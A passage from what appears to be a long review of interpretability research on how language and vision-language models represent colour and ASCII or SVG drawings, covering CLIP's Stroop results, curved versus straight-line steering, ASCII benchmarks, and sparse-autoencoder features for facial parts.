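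The steps of the HSV wheel are visually uneven, which may explain part of the bunching. For fully saturated colours at full brightness, the two 30-degree steps from 90 to 150 degrees, a mostly green stretch, total about 57 units in CIELAB, while the two from red at 0 degrees to yellow at 60 degrees total about 114. A model that matched human colour distances would therefore also bunch the greens. To isolate the effect of colour names, researchers would have to space the hues evenly in CIELAB and check whether the vectors still bunched.

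The uneven ring helps predict the models' behaviour. When asked which of several coloured squares was most like a target, the models were more confident if the chosen square's vector was much more similar to the target's than the other squares' vectors were. This correlation was between 0.78 and 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the HSV wheel. However, the two measures predicted the choice itself about equally well. CIELAB would have been a fairer comparison here too, and the test measured correlations without changing anything inside the models.

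### The word "red" in blue ink

In the Stroop task, a standard psychological test since 1935, people name the ink colour of a word, such as "RED" printed in blue. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink colour differ. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave this task to several models, including CLIP. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, and its training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. It answers a question by picking the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's.

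Teker and colleagues combined ten colour words with ten ink colours. When the word and the ink differed, CLIP picked the right caption about the word for 97.8% of the images, but about the ink for only 20%. CLIP could identify the ink colour better when there was no readable colour word. It chose the right colour every time when the letters had too little contrast to read, and it chose the ink colour in about 78% of cases when the words were scrambled, such as "GRIV".

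The researchers then edited the image vectors. They subtracted the average for one ink or word and added the average for another, changing only the numbers that stayed fairly constant across examples of the concept. An edit succeeded if the image ended up more similar to the caption for the new colour than to the one for the old colour. Changing the word always succeeded, while changing the ink succeeded in 36.67% of cases, which corresponds to 33 of the 90 ordered pairs of inks. This score depends only on where the vector ends up, so an edit could move it a long way towards the new ink and still fail.

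The word edits were also larger, with an average length of 6.36 against 2.99 for the ink edits. Doubling the ink edits made them almost as long as the word edits but did not help, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. The vectors for different inks also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.79, so subtracting one and adding another largely cancelled out. Teker and colleagues caution that their method probably underestimates how well one can steer ink colour, since an average may miss colour information that is spread more widely.

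The low score for ink is consistent with the success with photographs. Savietto and colleagues edited 256 vectors per image, mostly in pictures without a competing colour word, whereas Teker and colleagues edited a single vector for the whole image, in which word and ink compete. CLIP's training may contribute to the imbalance between word and ink, because captions often repeat the words in a picture but seldom mention the colour of the letters.

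Models that write their answers can give more weight to the ink colour. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across nine wordings of a question about the ink. The ink colour must therefore have been available to the model even when it answered with the written word.

A system can favour written colours over seen ones and still use related vectors for both. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), researchers took a vector for red from Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model, and added it to the image positions in PaliGemma2, a vision-language model, while it processed a yellow-orange picture. As they increased the vector's strength, the most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange, and then to red. A vector learned from text can therefore affect an answer about a seen colour. But it may only make the word "red" more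 likely, without changing anything else the model infers from the picture. Asking which fruit has the same colour would be a better test than asking for the colour's name.

A model can also show the result in a drawing, without using a colour word in its answer. In *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), Show-o2, a model that processes text and generates images, drew a picture from two hidden states, one from a describing word such as a colour and one from a pronoun that stood for an object. Swapping the describing word's state changed the pictured colour, with the object still present, in 3 of 8 new pairs. Swapping the pronoun's state changed the object in 13 of 16 cases. The state of a colour word can determine a drawn colour, but eight pairs are too few to establish how reliably.

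### Why a straight line leaves the circle

The path from one colour to another matters only for a partial change, because a complete swap ends at the new colour whichever path it takes. If hues lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two hues θ degrees apart is cos(θ/2) from the centre. This distance is 0.87 for hues 60 degrees apart, 0.5 for hues 120 degrees apart, and 0 for opposite hues. The straight line therefore passes through a region where the model may have no normal states, while a path along the circle passes through the hues in between.

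*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B, using weekdays, months, letters and ages. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the state along either the curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the neighbouring values in order. Along the straight line, they often jumped between distant values. On average, the model's output probabilities strayed 2.8 times as far from those it produces without edits when the state followed a straight line as when it followed the curve. The researchers found similar jumps when they steered positions on grids that Llama had learned from its prompt, and in a small video model of a car climbing a hill, where straight-line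 steering blurred the car.

The smoothness may come partly from the edit's location, since Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues found that answers changed in steps when they edited weekday states at layer 2, but more smoothly when they edited layer 28. Smooth answers after a late edit therefore don't show that the model represents intermediate values in earlier layers.

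Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested a quantity that does vary continuously. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers with a given average and standard deviation, and the model learned to predict further numbers that roughly matched both. They then tried to move its predictions from an average of 300 towards 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. When they steered along a straight line, the predictions at the halfway point spread out much more than intended. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

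Both methods need labelled examples to define the curve. The method in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) does not require labelling the average states or specifying their order in advance. The paper tests it on four arithmetic tasks. The method might suit colour, where names divide up the hues unevenly, but none of these studies of curved steering tested colour.

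Colour also differs from weekdays in that grey lies at the centre of the colour wheel, whereas no day lies midway between all seven. If a model represents chroma as distance from the centre, a straight path from red to green should sensibly pass through greyish colours. Researchers would therefore need to include greys and muted colours, as well as vivid hues, when they map the model's normal states to tell whether a path has left them.

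### What is missing for text-only models

The closest experiment in a text-only model swaps one colour label for another. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well researchers can change one attribute of a thing inside a model without changing the others. It includes 563 physical objects, with their colour, size, texture and biological category. The researchers ran Llama2-7B on one text, copied the part of its state thought to encode an attribute, and pasted it into the model's run on another text. If that part encodes colour, copying it from a text about a tomato into one about a banana should make the model call the banana red without changing the size it gives.

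The score is the average of how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. For physical objects, Huang and colleagues average this score over all four attributes. The test treats colour names as separate labels, so if the right answer is red, orange is as wrong as blue. A high score could therefore show that the model uses stored colours, but not that it uses similarities between them.

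Loyola and colleagues, among others, have measured such similarities in text-only models, but they did not edit the models. A model can arrange concepts in a circle and still calculate another way, as Feucht and colleagues showed for the months of the year. To test whether a model uses its arrangement of hues, researchers could take its average states for several colour words in the same sentence frames and move the state for "red" towards "yellow", both in a straight line and along a curve. The model would then have to name a fruit of that colour, so that the edit couldn't succeed just by making a colour word more likely. If the model used the arrangement, it should name an orange partway along the curve more often than after random edits of the same length.

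## How well models read and draw ASCII art

A drawing can reveal details of how a model represents something that a one-word answer can't, such as the position of an animal's ears. Text-only models can draw in ASCII art, which makes pictures from rows of typed characters. But a model that represents a cat's shape accurately may still draw it badly because it puts characters in the wrong columns, so how much a drawing can reveal depends on how well models draw in ASCII.

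### Two dimensions in one line

Here is a common three-line cat:

```
 /\_/\
( o.o )
 > ^ <
```

People see at once that the nose is below the middle of the head and above the mouth. The model receives the rows one after another (⏎ marks the start of a new line):

```
 /\_/\⏎( o.o )⏎ > ^ <
```

The nose, a full stop, is the 11th character in this sequence. The underscore directly above it is the 4th and the caret directly below it is the 19th, so these neighbours are seven and eight places away. In a drawing with rows of 60 characters, they would be 61 places away. The distance also varies when rows differ in length.

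Tokens make this harder. A model might receive the cat in 12 pieces, separated here by vertical bars:

```
 /|\_|/\|⏎|(| o|.o| )|⏎| >| ^| <
```

The nose is now five tokens from the underscore and four from the caret, even though the underscore is closer in characters. To work out which characters line up vertically, the model has to know how many characters each token contains and add them up from the start of each row. In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) suspect that this is the main obstacle to reading text drawings. They show a small drawing of a dog that is split into 13 tokens without regard to its shape. A model that draws by writing code doesn't have to count characters, because it can give positions as numbers.

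Models can get around the problem by spelling. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on tasks that depend on single characters, including maps, tree diagrams and board games. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, split the tokens of a game board into characters one by one. This takes many tokens. When the task was to reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes, R1 succeeded 94% of the time and used about 2,100 tokens per task. DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, used 21 tokens per task and never succeeded.

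Models can get some information about columns without spelling out the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes internal features that track line width in characters, and others that respond to how much room was left when a line ended early. These features help a model predict line breaks and the words that follow them. Keeping the parts of a picture aligned over many rows may require more than these features.

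Models also have trouble copying repetitive text. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made up of two different symbols exactly. All three often failed, and accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. Wen and colleagues think that models find their place by matching the last few characters, which doesn't work if the same few characters occur throughout the string. Many text drawings, such as a wall of identical bricks, are repetitive in this way.

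They address this by giving each token a row number and a column number. A one-layer model with this change, trained only to copy, perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those it was trained on. They did not test the method on drawings. If tokens contain several characters, a token's column number would still differ from its column on the page.

### Reading a drawing

ASCIIEval contains 3,526 drawings of 359 concepts, made by human artists. The model picks what a drawing shows from four options. The wrong options come from the same group as the right one, so "dog" might be listed with three other animals. Jia and colleagues removed words from the drawings and averaged the scores over concepts so that popular subjects don't dominate. They gave models each drawing as text, as an image, or as both.

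| Model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% | 36.7% |

Three people averaged 98.3% on samples of 100 drawings, where guessing would give 25%. Assuming each model guessed when it didn't recognise a drawing, GPT-5 recognised about 41% from text and DeepSeek-V3 about 15%. GPT-5 scored far higher when given the same drawings as images, so it could recognise most of the objects by shape but often failed to extract the shapes from text.

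Models given drawings as text did best on small ones. Jia and colleagues point out that a few consecutive characters can identify the subject of a small drawing, as the string `() '';` does for a dog's head. The shapes in large drawings span many rows, and models read those drawings better as images. This suggests that a model given text often recognises a familiar fragment rather than the whole picture.

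A training experiment fits this explanation. Training Qwen3-8B on drawings and their correct answers didn't help, but training it on GPT-5's written explanations of what the parts of each drawing depict raised its score from 28.3% to 35.7%. Jia and colleagues think the model learned to name fragments and combine them, and they doubt that its sense of space improved.

Another of their tests is less informative than it looks. They took 100 drawings that the vision-language model Llava-v1.6-34B had identified correctly and replaced 20% of the visible characters with spaces. The model still got 84% right from text, and people got 94%. But Llava scored only 28.6% from text on the whole benchmark, so many of its original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. It could repeat those guesses after the change because the question and the options were the same.

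A model given ASCII art as an image may still read the characters and miss the shape, much as CLIP read the word "red" and missed the blue ink. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, gave GPT-4o images of negative words whose letters were made of either solid blocks or positive words, and asked it for the emotional tone. It was right every time with the blocks and never with the positive words. Lowering the image resolution, which blurs the characters, raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on ASCIIEval from 34.8% to 52.3%.

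Scores depend heavily on the test. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,135 drawings in 752 classes and, like ASCIIEval, offers four options per question. Given only the text, GPT-4o averaged 80.3% across classes, nearly twice its score on ASCIIEval. The two tests differ in both their drawings and their wrong options, and a dog is much easier to tell from a teapot than from a wolf. A model may therefore need only a rough idea of the subject to score well on a four-option test.

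Scores drop sharply when models aren't given answer options. In *Unlocking the Latent Canvas*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to say in their own words what a text drawing shows. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 30.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 15% and GPT-5.2 14%.

*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested letters and digits instead of pictures, using 500 random strings of 7 to 15 characters in more than 50 ASCII fonts. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, read a single string exactly, either from text or from an image. Gemini 3 Flash did best from text, with answers that had an average similarity of 39% to the correct string. Exact match is a strict standard, since a model that read each character correctly 80% of the time would get only about 9% of 11-character strings right. But such a model would still have read some strings exactly, so the tested models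 were well below that level. Chong expects most people to pass but reports no human scores.

### Drawing on request

Drawings are harder to score than answers. Luo and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o draw five pictures for each class, turned the pictures into CLIP vectors and measured their similarity. A useful similarity score would be higher for two drawings of the same class than for two of different classes. The probability of this for randomly chosen pairs, called the AUC, was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

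The AUC reached 0.83 when Luo and colleagues kept only classes whose drawings were very similar on average. But this filter selects for high scores on same-class pairs, which by itself raises the AUC. The researchers blame both the drawings and CLIP, and the AUC can't separate their effects, so it isn't a sound basis for ranking models.

Zheng and colleagues used a judge instead. Gemini 3 Pro looked at each drawing as text and as an image and gave it five marks, which they combined as follows:

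score = 0.35·I + 0.25·S + 0.15·C + 0.15·L + 0.10·E

The judge marks each drawing on how well it follows the details of the request (I), whether the subject is recognisable (S), whether the lines connect (C), whether the parts are in sensible places (L), and how free it is of stray characters (E). The judge's marks correlated at 0.85 with the average marks of three people.

They also trained their own model, SVE-ASCII. They collected drawings from the web, had Gemini 3 Pro produce variants, and trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to draw and describe ASCII art. The benchmark has 200 drawing requests, some from SVE-ASCII's training data and the rest new. The last column repeats the open-ended recognition test.

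| Model | Drawing, requests from training | Drawing, new requests | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.742 | 0.722 | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.633 | 0.650 | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.522 | 0.505 | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.474 | 0.528 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 0.398 | 0.342 | 3.5% |
| SVE-ASCII | 0.929 | 0.703 | 20.0% |

These scores date from March 2026 and newer models have since come out, so they are a lower bound on what models can do now. A model that draws better than another can still be worse at recognising drawings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew best of the commercial models but recognised half as many drawings as Gemini 3.0 Flash, which drew much worse.

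Zheng and colleagues report that learning to draw also improves reading. Their model recognised 14% of drawings when trained only to describe them, and 20% when also trained to draw them. The difference, which they report as a 42.9% improvement, is about 12 more drawings out of 200, and some of it could be luck.

### Reading a layout and writing one

*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which models don't have to draw what anything looks like. Its dataset, Text2Space, describes the relative positions of up to eight named items, for example that one is above or to the lower left of another. Each description is paired with an ASCII grid that has the items in the right cells, and models have to convert between the two in both directions.

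Before any extra training, all six models scored higher on reading than on writing, by 13 to 27 percentage points. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5% for reading and 53.6% for writing, and Qwen3-30B scored 55.8% and 29.2%. However, the two scores measure slightly different things. The reading score is the share of a model's own statements that fit the grid, so a model can score well by stating only the obvious relations. The writing score is the share of all the given relations, including the hard ones, that the model's grid satisfies.

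A more convincing comparison, which used the same questions throughout, shows that two models could use a correct grid but often couldn't draw one themselves. GPT-4.1 answered 85.8% of questions about the items correctly from the description alone, 92.8% when also given a correct grid, and 83.8% when it first drew its own grid. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 75.0%, 83.7% and 66.6%.

Training can reverse the gap between reading and writing. After Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to write grids, it scored 67.9% for writing and 53.5% for reading. Its score on questions answered from descriptions alone, without drawing anything, also rose from 75.0% to 82.2%. Training it only to read grids instead lowered that score slightly, from 75.0% to 73.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that building layouts is what improves spatial reasoning. Their results on other benchmarks are less clear, because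 on SpartQA, training on reading alone helped about as much as training on writing (44.2 and 43.3 points).

### A copy, a convention or a composition

A model that draws the three-line cat may have memorised it, since many web pages contain it. It may instead have learned a convention, such as using a pair of slashes for an ear and `o.o` for a face, which it can reuse for a fox. Or it may compose the picture by choosing parts to suit the request and working out where each one goes. One drawing can involve all three. The distinction matters for interpretation because memorised parts show what some artist drew, conventional parts show how people usually draw cats, and only composed parts depend on how the model handles the particular request.

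Early chatbots often seemed to copy existing ASCII art. In *Testing the Depth of ChatGPT's Comprehension via Cross-Modal Tasks Based on ASCII-Art*, Bayani (2023) noted that GPT-3.5 sometimes produced decent drawings that had little to do with the request, and suspected that it was returning pieces from the web. When Google's Bard was asked to write a phrase in ASCII letters, it drew a mangled cow and rated the result 7 out of 10. AI Weirdness' *what does this say* suggests that the cow came from Cowsay, a Linux program that prints cows in this style.

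Searching public collections for near matches is one way to check for copying. Jia and colleagues used a suitable measure to remove duplicates from their benchmark. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one drawing into the other, divided by the length of the existing drawing, and treated anything below 0.3 as a repeat. Closing the cat's eyes, by changing `o.o` to `-.-`, takes two edits in 21 characters, or 0.095, so the sleepy cat counts as a repeat. But finding no match proves little, because the full training data of commercial models is not public.

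Comparing familiar and new requests avoids this problem when the researchers control the training. SVE-ASCII scored 0.929 on requests from its training data and 0.703 on new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well on both sets, so the new requests weren't simply harder, and some of SVE-ASCII's success must come from memory. Training still raised its score by 0.361 on new requests, about two thirds of the 0.531 gain on familiar ones. The share of the gain that carried over may be smaller than this, because Gemini 3 Pro produced many of the training drawings, wrote the new requests and judged the results.

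The models could have carried over conventions, composition or both. Zheng and colleagues found signs of convention when they made variants of existing drawings. Gemini 3 Pro could turn a drawing of a car into a bus and a delivery truck, since all three can be drawn as a box on wheels, but attempts to turn rabbits into foxes or cats were often unconvincing. In another example, a model drew a poor cup from scratch and a much better one after seeing a drawing of a book in the required style. It had no cup to copy, but the book showed a way to draw edges and corners. Features inside a model that are active on ASCII faces in many styles would be further evidence of a convention rather than one stored string.

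Composition is easiest to detect when the request is arbitrary. Chong's random strings rule out a memorised answer, but a model could still know the letter shapes from public fonts. Text2Space is a stronger test because a random arrangement of items has no standard picture, and GPT-4.1 still satisfied more than half of the relations. But its grids contain names, so they test placement and not depiction. A request for a detail, such as a star on the base of an alarm clock, tests depiction but involves little placement, because the model can add one character to a stock clock. To test both, researchers could ask for a cat with its ears below its chin and its mouth between its ears. A memorised cat would fail, and a model following the usual way of drawing cats would include the ears but put them in the wrong place.

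## Internal features for parts of a text drawing

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported internal features that link marks in a text drawing to what they depict. One such feature might respond to the `o.o` in the three-line cat, to a black circle in drawing code and to the word "eye" in a sentence. A model that merely reproduced the cat from memory would not need a feature like this. The researchers found the features with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Engels and colleagues used to find the circles of days and months.

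### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a hidden state

A hidden state holds many things at once. For a circle in a drawing, it might hold the circle's size, its colour and the body part it depicts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few features, chosen from a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet. The first half of the network computes how active each feature i is in a state h:

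fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

The second half rebuilds the state from these activities:

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity. Suppose a state is (1.2, 1.6) and the stock contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two directions together rebuild the state exactly, with activities of 1.2 and 1.6. The third does so alone, with an activity of 2. The activity penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the third direction, so training favours the single feature.

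The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction left up to 35% of the variance in the model's states unexplained. About 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. They also look at which words the feature makes more likely in the model's output. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted a proposed label. Labels fit the strongest activations best. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other bridges and monuments.

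### One feature for eyes in prose, characters and code

In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for such features in ASCII art and in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes with positions and colours. They had Claude draw smiley faces in both formats, removed all comments and descriptions, and recorded which features were active in Claude Haiku 3.5. One feature responded to the eyes in both faces and to prose about eyes in several languages.

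An "@" by itself did not activate the feature. In the ASCII face, the top two lines of the head were enough context: an underscore, a forehead made of slashes, and the two @s. In the SVG, a circle for the face had to come before the eyes. When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the feature no longer activated.

Part of this result is expected because the hidden state at an "@" depends only on the text before it. If the eyes come first, the model cannot yet distinguish them from any other pair of @s. The finding that two lines of outline were enough is more informative, and it is consistent with Jia and colleagues' suggestion that models recognise small drawings from familiar fragments.

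Moving the eyes in the SVG code also changes the picture, because later shapes cover earlier ones and a filled face would hide eyes drawn before it. A fairer test would draw the face as an outline, so that the eyes are visible in either order.

Tarng and colleagues report that the eye feature was sensitive to the number of characters in each ASCII line, the colour of the SVG circles, and the picture's width and height. They later describe the features in both models as quite resilient to changes in colour or radius. They give no figures for either claim, so it is unclear how much colour affects whether a circle counts as an eye.

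### The red collar

Tarng and colleagues studied a more complex drawing, an SVG dog, using the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant). They found features for many body parts, and the ones for eyes, mouth and nose also responded to the ASCII face.

They then reordered the code, scattering the four circles that make up the eyes. The eye feature lost activity only on the circle they had moved above the torso. The other three still activated it, but so did the ears and the nose to some extent. Once the code is clearly drawing an animal, the model seems to treat many round shapes as possible eyes. Tarng and colleagues compare this to people seeing faces in clouds.

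The mouth feature's error was clearer. In the original code, it responded most to the left jowl, one of the curves that form the mouth. It also responded to the start of the tail curve, but stopped when its coordinates began. After Tarng and colleagues moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes, the feature responded most to the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle, and stayed active into the code for the bell.

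This misreading is some of the best evidence in the study that the feature stands for a mouth and not for a particular string of code. Harding proposed that a representation must be able to misrepresent, and here the mouth feature responds to a collar. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether it responded to the collar's colour and shape or to its closeness to the eyes, in the code or in the picture. One could test these explanations separately by making the collar blue, then by changing its coordinates without moving its line of code.

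A dog drawn by a person gave similar results. Its nose came before its eyes in the code, and no nose feature activated until Tarng and colleagues moved the nose after the eyes. In a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, they found features for wheels, feet and a tail, and the wings activated a feature for soft or fluffy texture.

### From a smile to a frown

Tarng and colleagues tested whether such features also affect what a model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the unlabelled code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew nearly the same face with a slightly lower smile. They then steered it with features they had found in ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats.

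Suppressing a feature called "say smile" gave an SVG face a frown. At about half that strength, the face had a straight, neutral mouth. Suppressing the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Boosting "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and boosting "say wrinkles" added wrinkles.

The neutral mouth looks like evidence of a smooth scale of expressions inside the model, but the drawing format offers a simpler explanation. The code for the mouth in the prompt is `M 30 60 Q 50 80 70 60`, a curve from the point (30, 60) to (70, 60) that bends towards (50, 80). Vertical positions in SVG increase downwards, and the middle of the curve is at

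¼·60 + ½·80 + ¼·60 = 70

which is 10 units below the ends, so the mouth smiles. If the 80 becomes 60, the mouth is straight, and if it becomes 40, the middle rises to 50 and the mouth frowns. A steadily falling number would therefore pass through a neutral face even if the model had no representation of a neutral expression. Repeating the test with faces described in words would avoid this problem.

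Steering towards an animal changed the face's colours as well as its body parts. The face in the prompt was yellow. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Visual Features Across Modalities*, describes the study's figure as showing a grey cat, a brown owl, an orange lion and a pink unicorn with a yellow horn. The colours of the lion and the owl are roughly those of the real animals.

### Recognising and producing

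Tarng and colleagues distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from "motor" features, which promote words for it in the output. The motor feature "say smile" became active just before the smile in the ASCII face. Motor features worked better for steering than features that respond to the input. A feature that reliably detects smiles may not contain what a model needs to draw one, just as the best direction for reading a colour can be a poor one for changing it.

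Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had already measured a similar difference in Gemma-2 in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They sampled 100 features from every layer and gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 words it promotes. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the promoted words became.

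Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and features in the last third mostly had high output scores. One feature from layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature from layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

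Removing features with low output scores roughly doubled how often steered texts contained the promoted words. Part of that gain is expected, because the output score is based on the same words. AxBench, a separate benchmark for steering, is a better test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement there, but only relative to the scores published with AxBench. Filtering their own features raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

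Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), two of whom worked on the drawing study, use colour as the main example in a follow-up, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They compared two features that looked almost identical, taken from a cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. Both typically responded to the word "green" and to contexts about green, and both promoted words for green. In a question about the colour of grass, both were active on the same token, but suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. When the question asked for green's hex code, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

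The first feature was connected to later features for naming colours, and the second to later features for writing hex codes. To test whether such connections generally help predict what a feature does, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 meant that it always put the right one first and 0.5 was chance. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated the features, 0.446 with the promoted words added, and 0.381 with the later connections added instead. The promoted words could hardly have helped, since the features in each group promoted similar words. But the result shows that a label such as "say green" is not enough to predict what a feature does.

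*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. It suggests including similar features too, because an autoencoder may split one concept across several.

### How far the drawing study can be trusted

Anthropic published the drawing study in a collection of early results, which it asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Tarng and colleagues chose the drawings and features by hand. They do not report how many features they examined, how often steering failed, or what steering with random features of the same strength would have done. With up to 300 active features per token, a 200-token drawing can produce 60,000 activations, and some will seem to match parts of the drawing by chance. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath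 and Thompson, 2026) describes having so many active features as a practical problem even for short texts, and adds that many features concern only syntax or particular tokens.

The steering results are unlikely to be luck, though, because Tarng and colleagues found those features in prose and then used them on drawings. A feature that only promoted the word "cat" would not obviously add whiskers to a face. It is still worth checking whether the steered code contains the word, for instance in a comment, because the model could then draw a cat by following its own label.

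The study also provides little evidence about what a model can learn from text alone, because pictures of eyes may have helped form Claude's eye feature. Templeton and colleagues found that features of Claude 3 Sonnet responded to images as well as text, even though they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, reports a similar result using a different method, the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later. It multiplies the state by a matrix J, which describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and converts the result into scores for words. In one example, the lens showed Sonnet 4.5 recognising a picture of a face. The code released with the paper includes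 a demonstration on an ASCII face, in which the lens gives "nose" at the caret that forms the nose, although the prompt never contains that word. This is again a single chosen example, and it shows recognition but does not test whether the model uses that recognition to draw.

*How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) proposes that drawings made with different tools express one shared internal representation of a scene. Its evidence is that separate drawings from the same prompt often have similar compositions, but common drawing conventions could also explain the similarity. Internal features shared by ASCII and SVG drawings are more direct evidence, but those found so far represent parts such as eyes and mouths, not the layout of a whole scene.

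### A comparable test for colour

Tarng and colleagues studied mostly concrete things and asked whether models also have features for more abstract qualities, such as artistic style. Colour would be a natural next case, but SVG specifies colours explicitly, either in words, as in `fill="yellow"`, or in codes such as `#FFFF00`. A feature that responds to the word "yellow" in both prose and SVG may only be detecting the word. ASCII art has no colour, so a drawing can suggest yellow only through its subject, such as a banana.

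A test of recognition could therefore start with a feature for yellow found in prose and check whether it also responds to hex codes for yellows, but not to codes with similar digits that produce other colours. The next step could be to check whether the feature responds to an unlabelled ASCII banana. A response would show that the drawing had activated knowledge of the fruit's colour, which is a different ability from reading a colour code. The two green features suggest that a model may handle colour names and codes separately, so it might still represent yellow even if this feature did not respond to the codes.

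Researchers could test a feature for red by boosting it while the model copies the style of a picture whose colours are all hex codes. Converting the new codes to CIELAB would show how far the colours had moved towards red, compared with the effect of boosting random features. Steering towards a lion also changes colours, so the test should include several subjects, such as a face, a car and a plain square. A feature for red should redden all of them without changing their shapes.

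Intermediate colours need the same caution as the neutral mouth, because a model could produce them by changing a single number. Red, `#FF0000`, and yellow, `#FFFF00`, differ only in the amount of green light, and halfway between them is `#FF8000`, an orange. If the picture used colour words instead, the model would have no number to change, so writing "orange" at intermediate strengths would be better evidence that it places orange between red and yellow. Gemma-2 would suit this experiment because it is text-only and has publicly available sparse autoencoders.

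## What text-only models plan before they draw

A picture needs a layout as well as recognisable parts. When a model writes the code for the walls of a house, it has to leave room above them for the roof. The model may represent the layout in its hidden states before it writes anything, or it may work out the layout one command at a time.

### A unicorn and a vision check-up

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes pictures as points, lines and shapes. The drawing was crude, which Bubeck took as a sign that GPT-4 had not copied it from the internet, according to *What Would the Chatbot Say?* in Communications of the ACM. That is a reasonable argument against copying, but GPT-4 could still have combined a stock horse with a triangle. One drawing also can't show whether its faults come from a poor idea of a unicorn or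 from trouble with TikZ.

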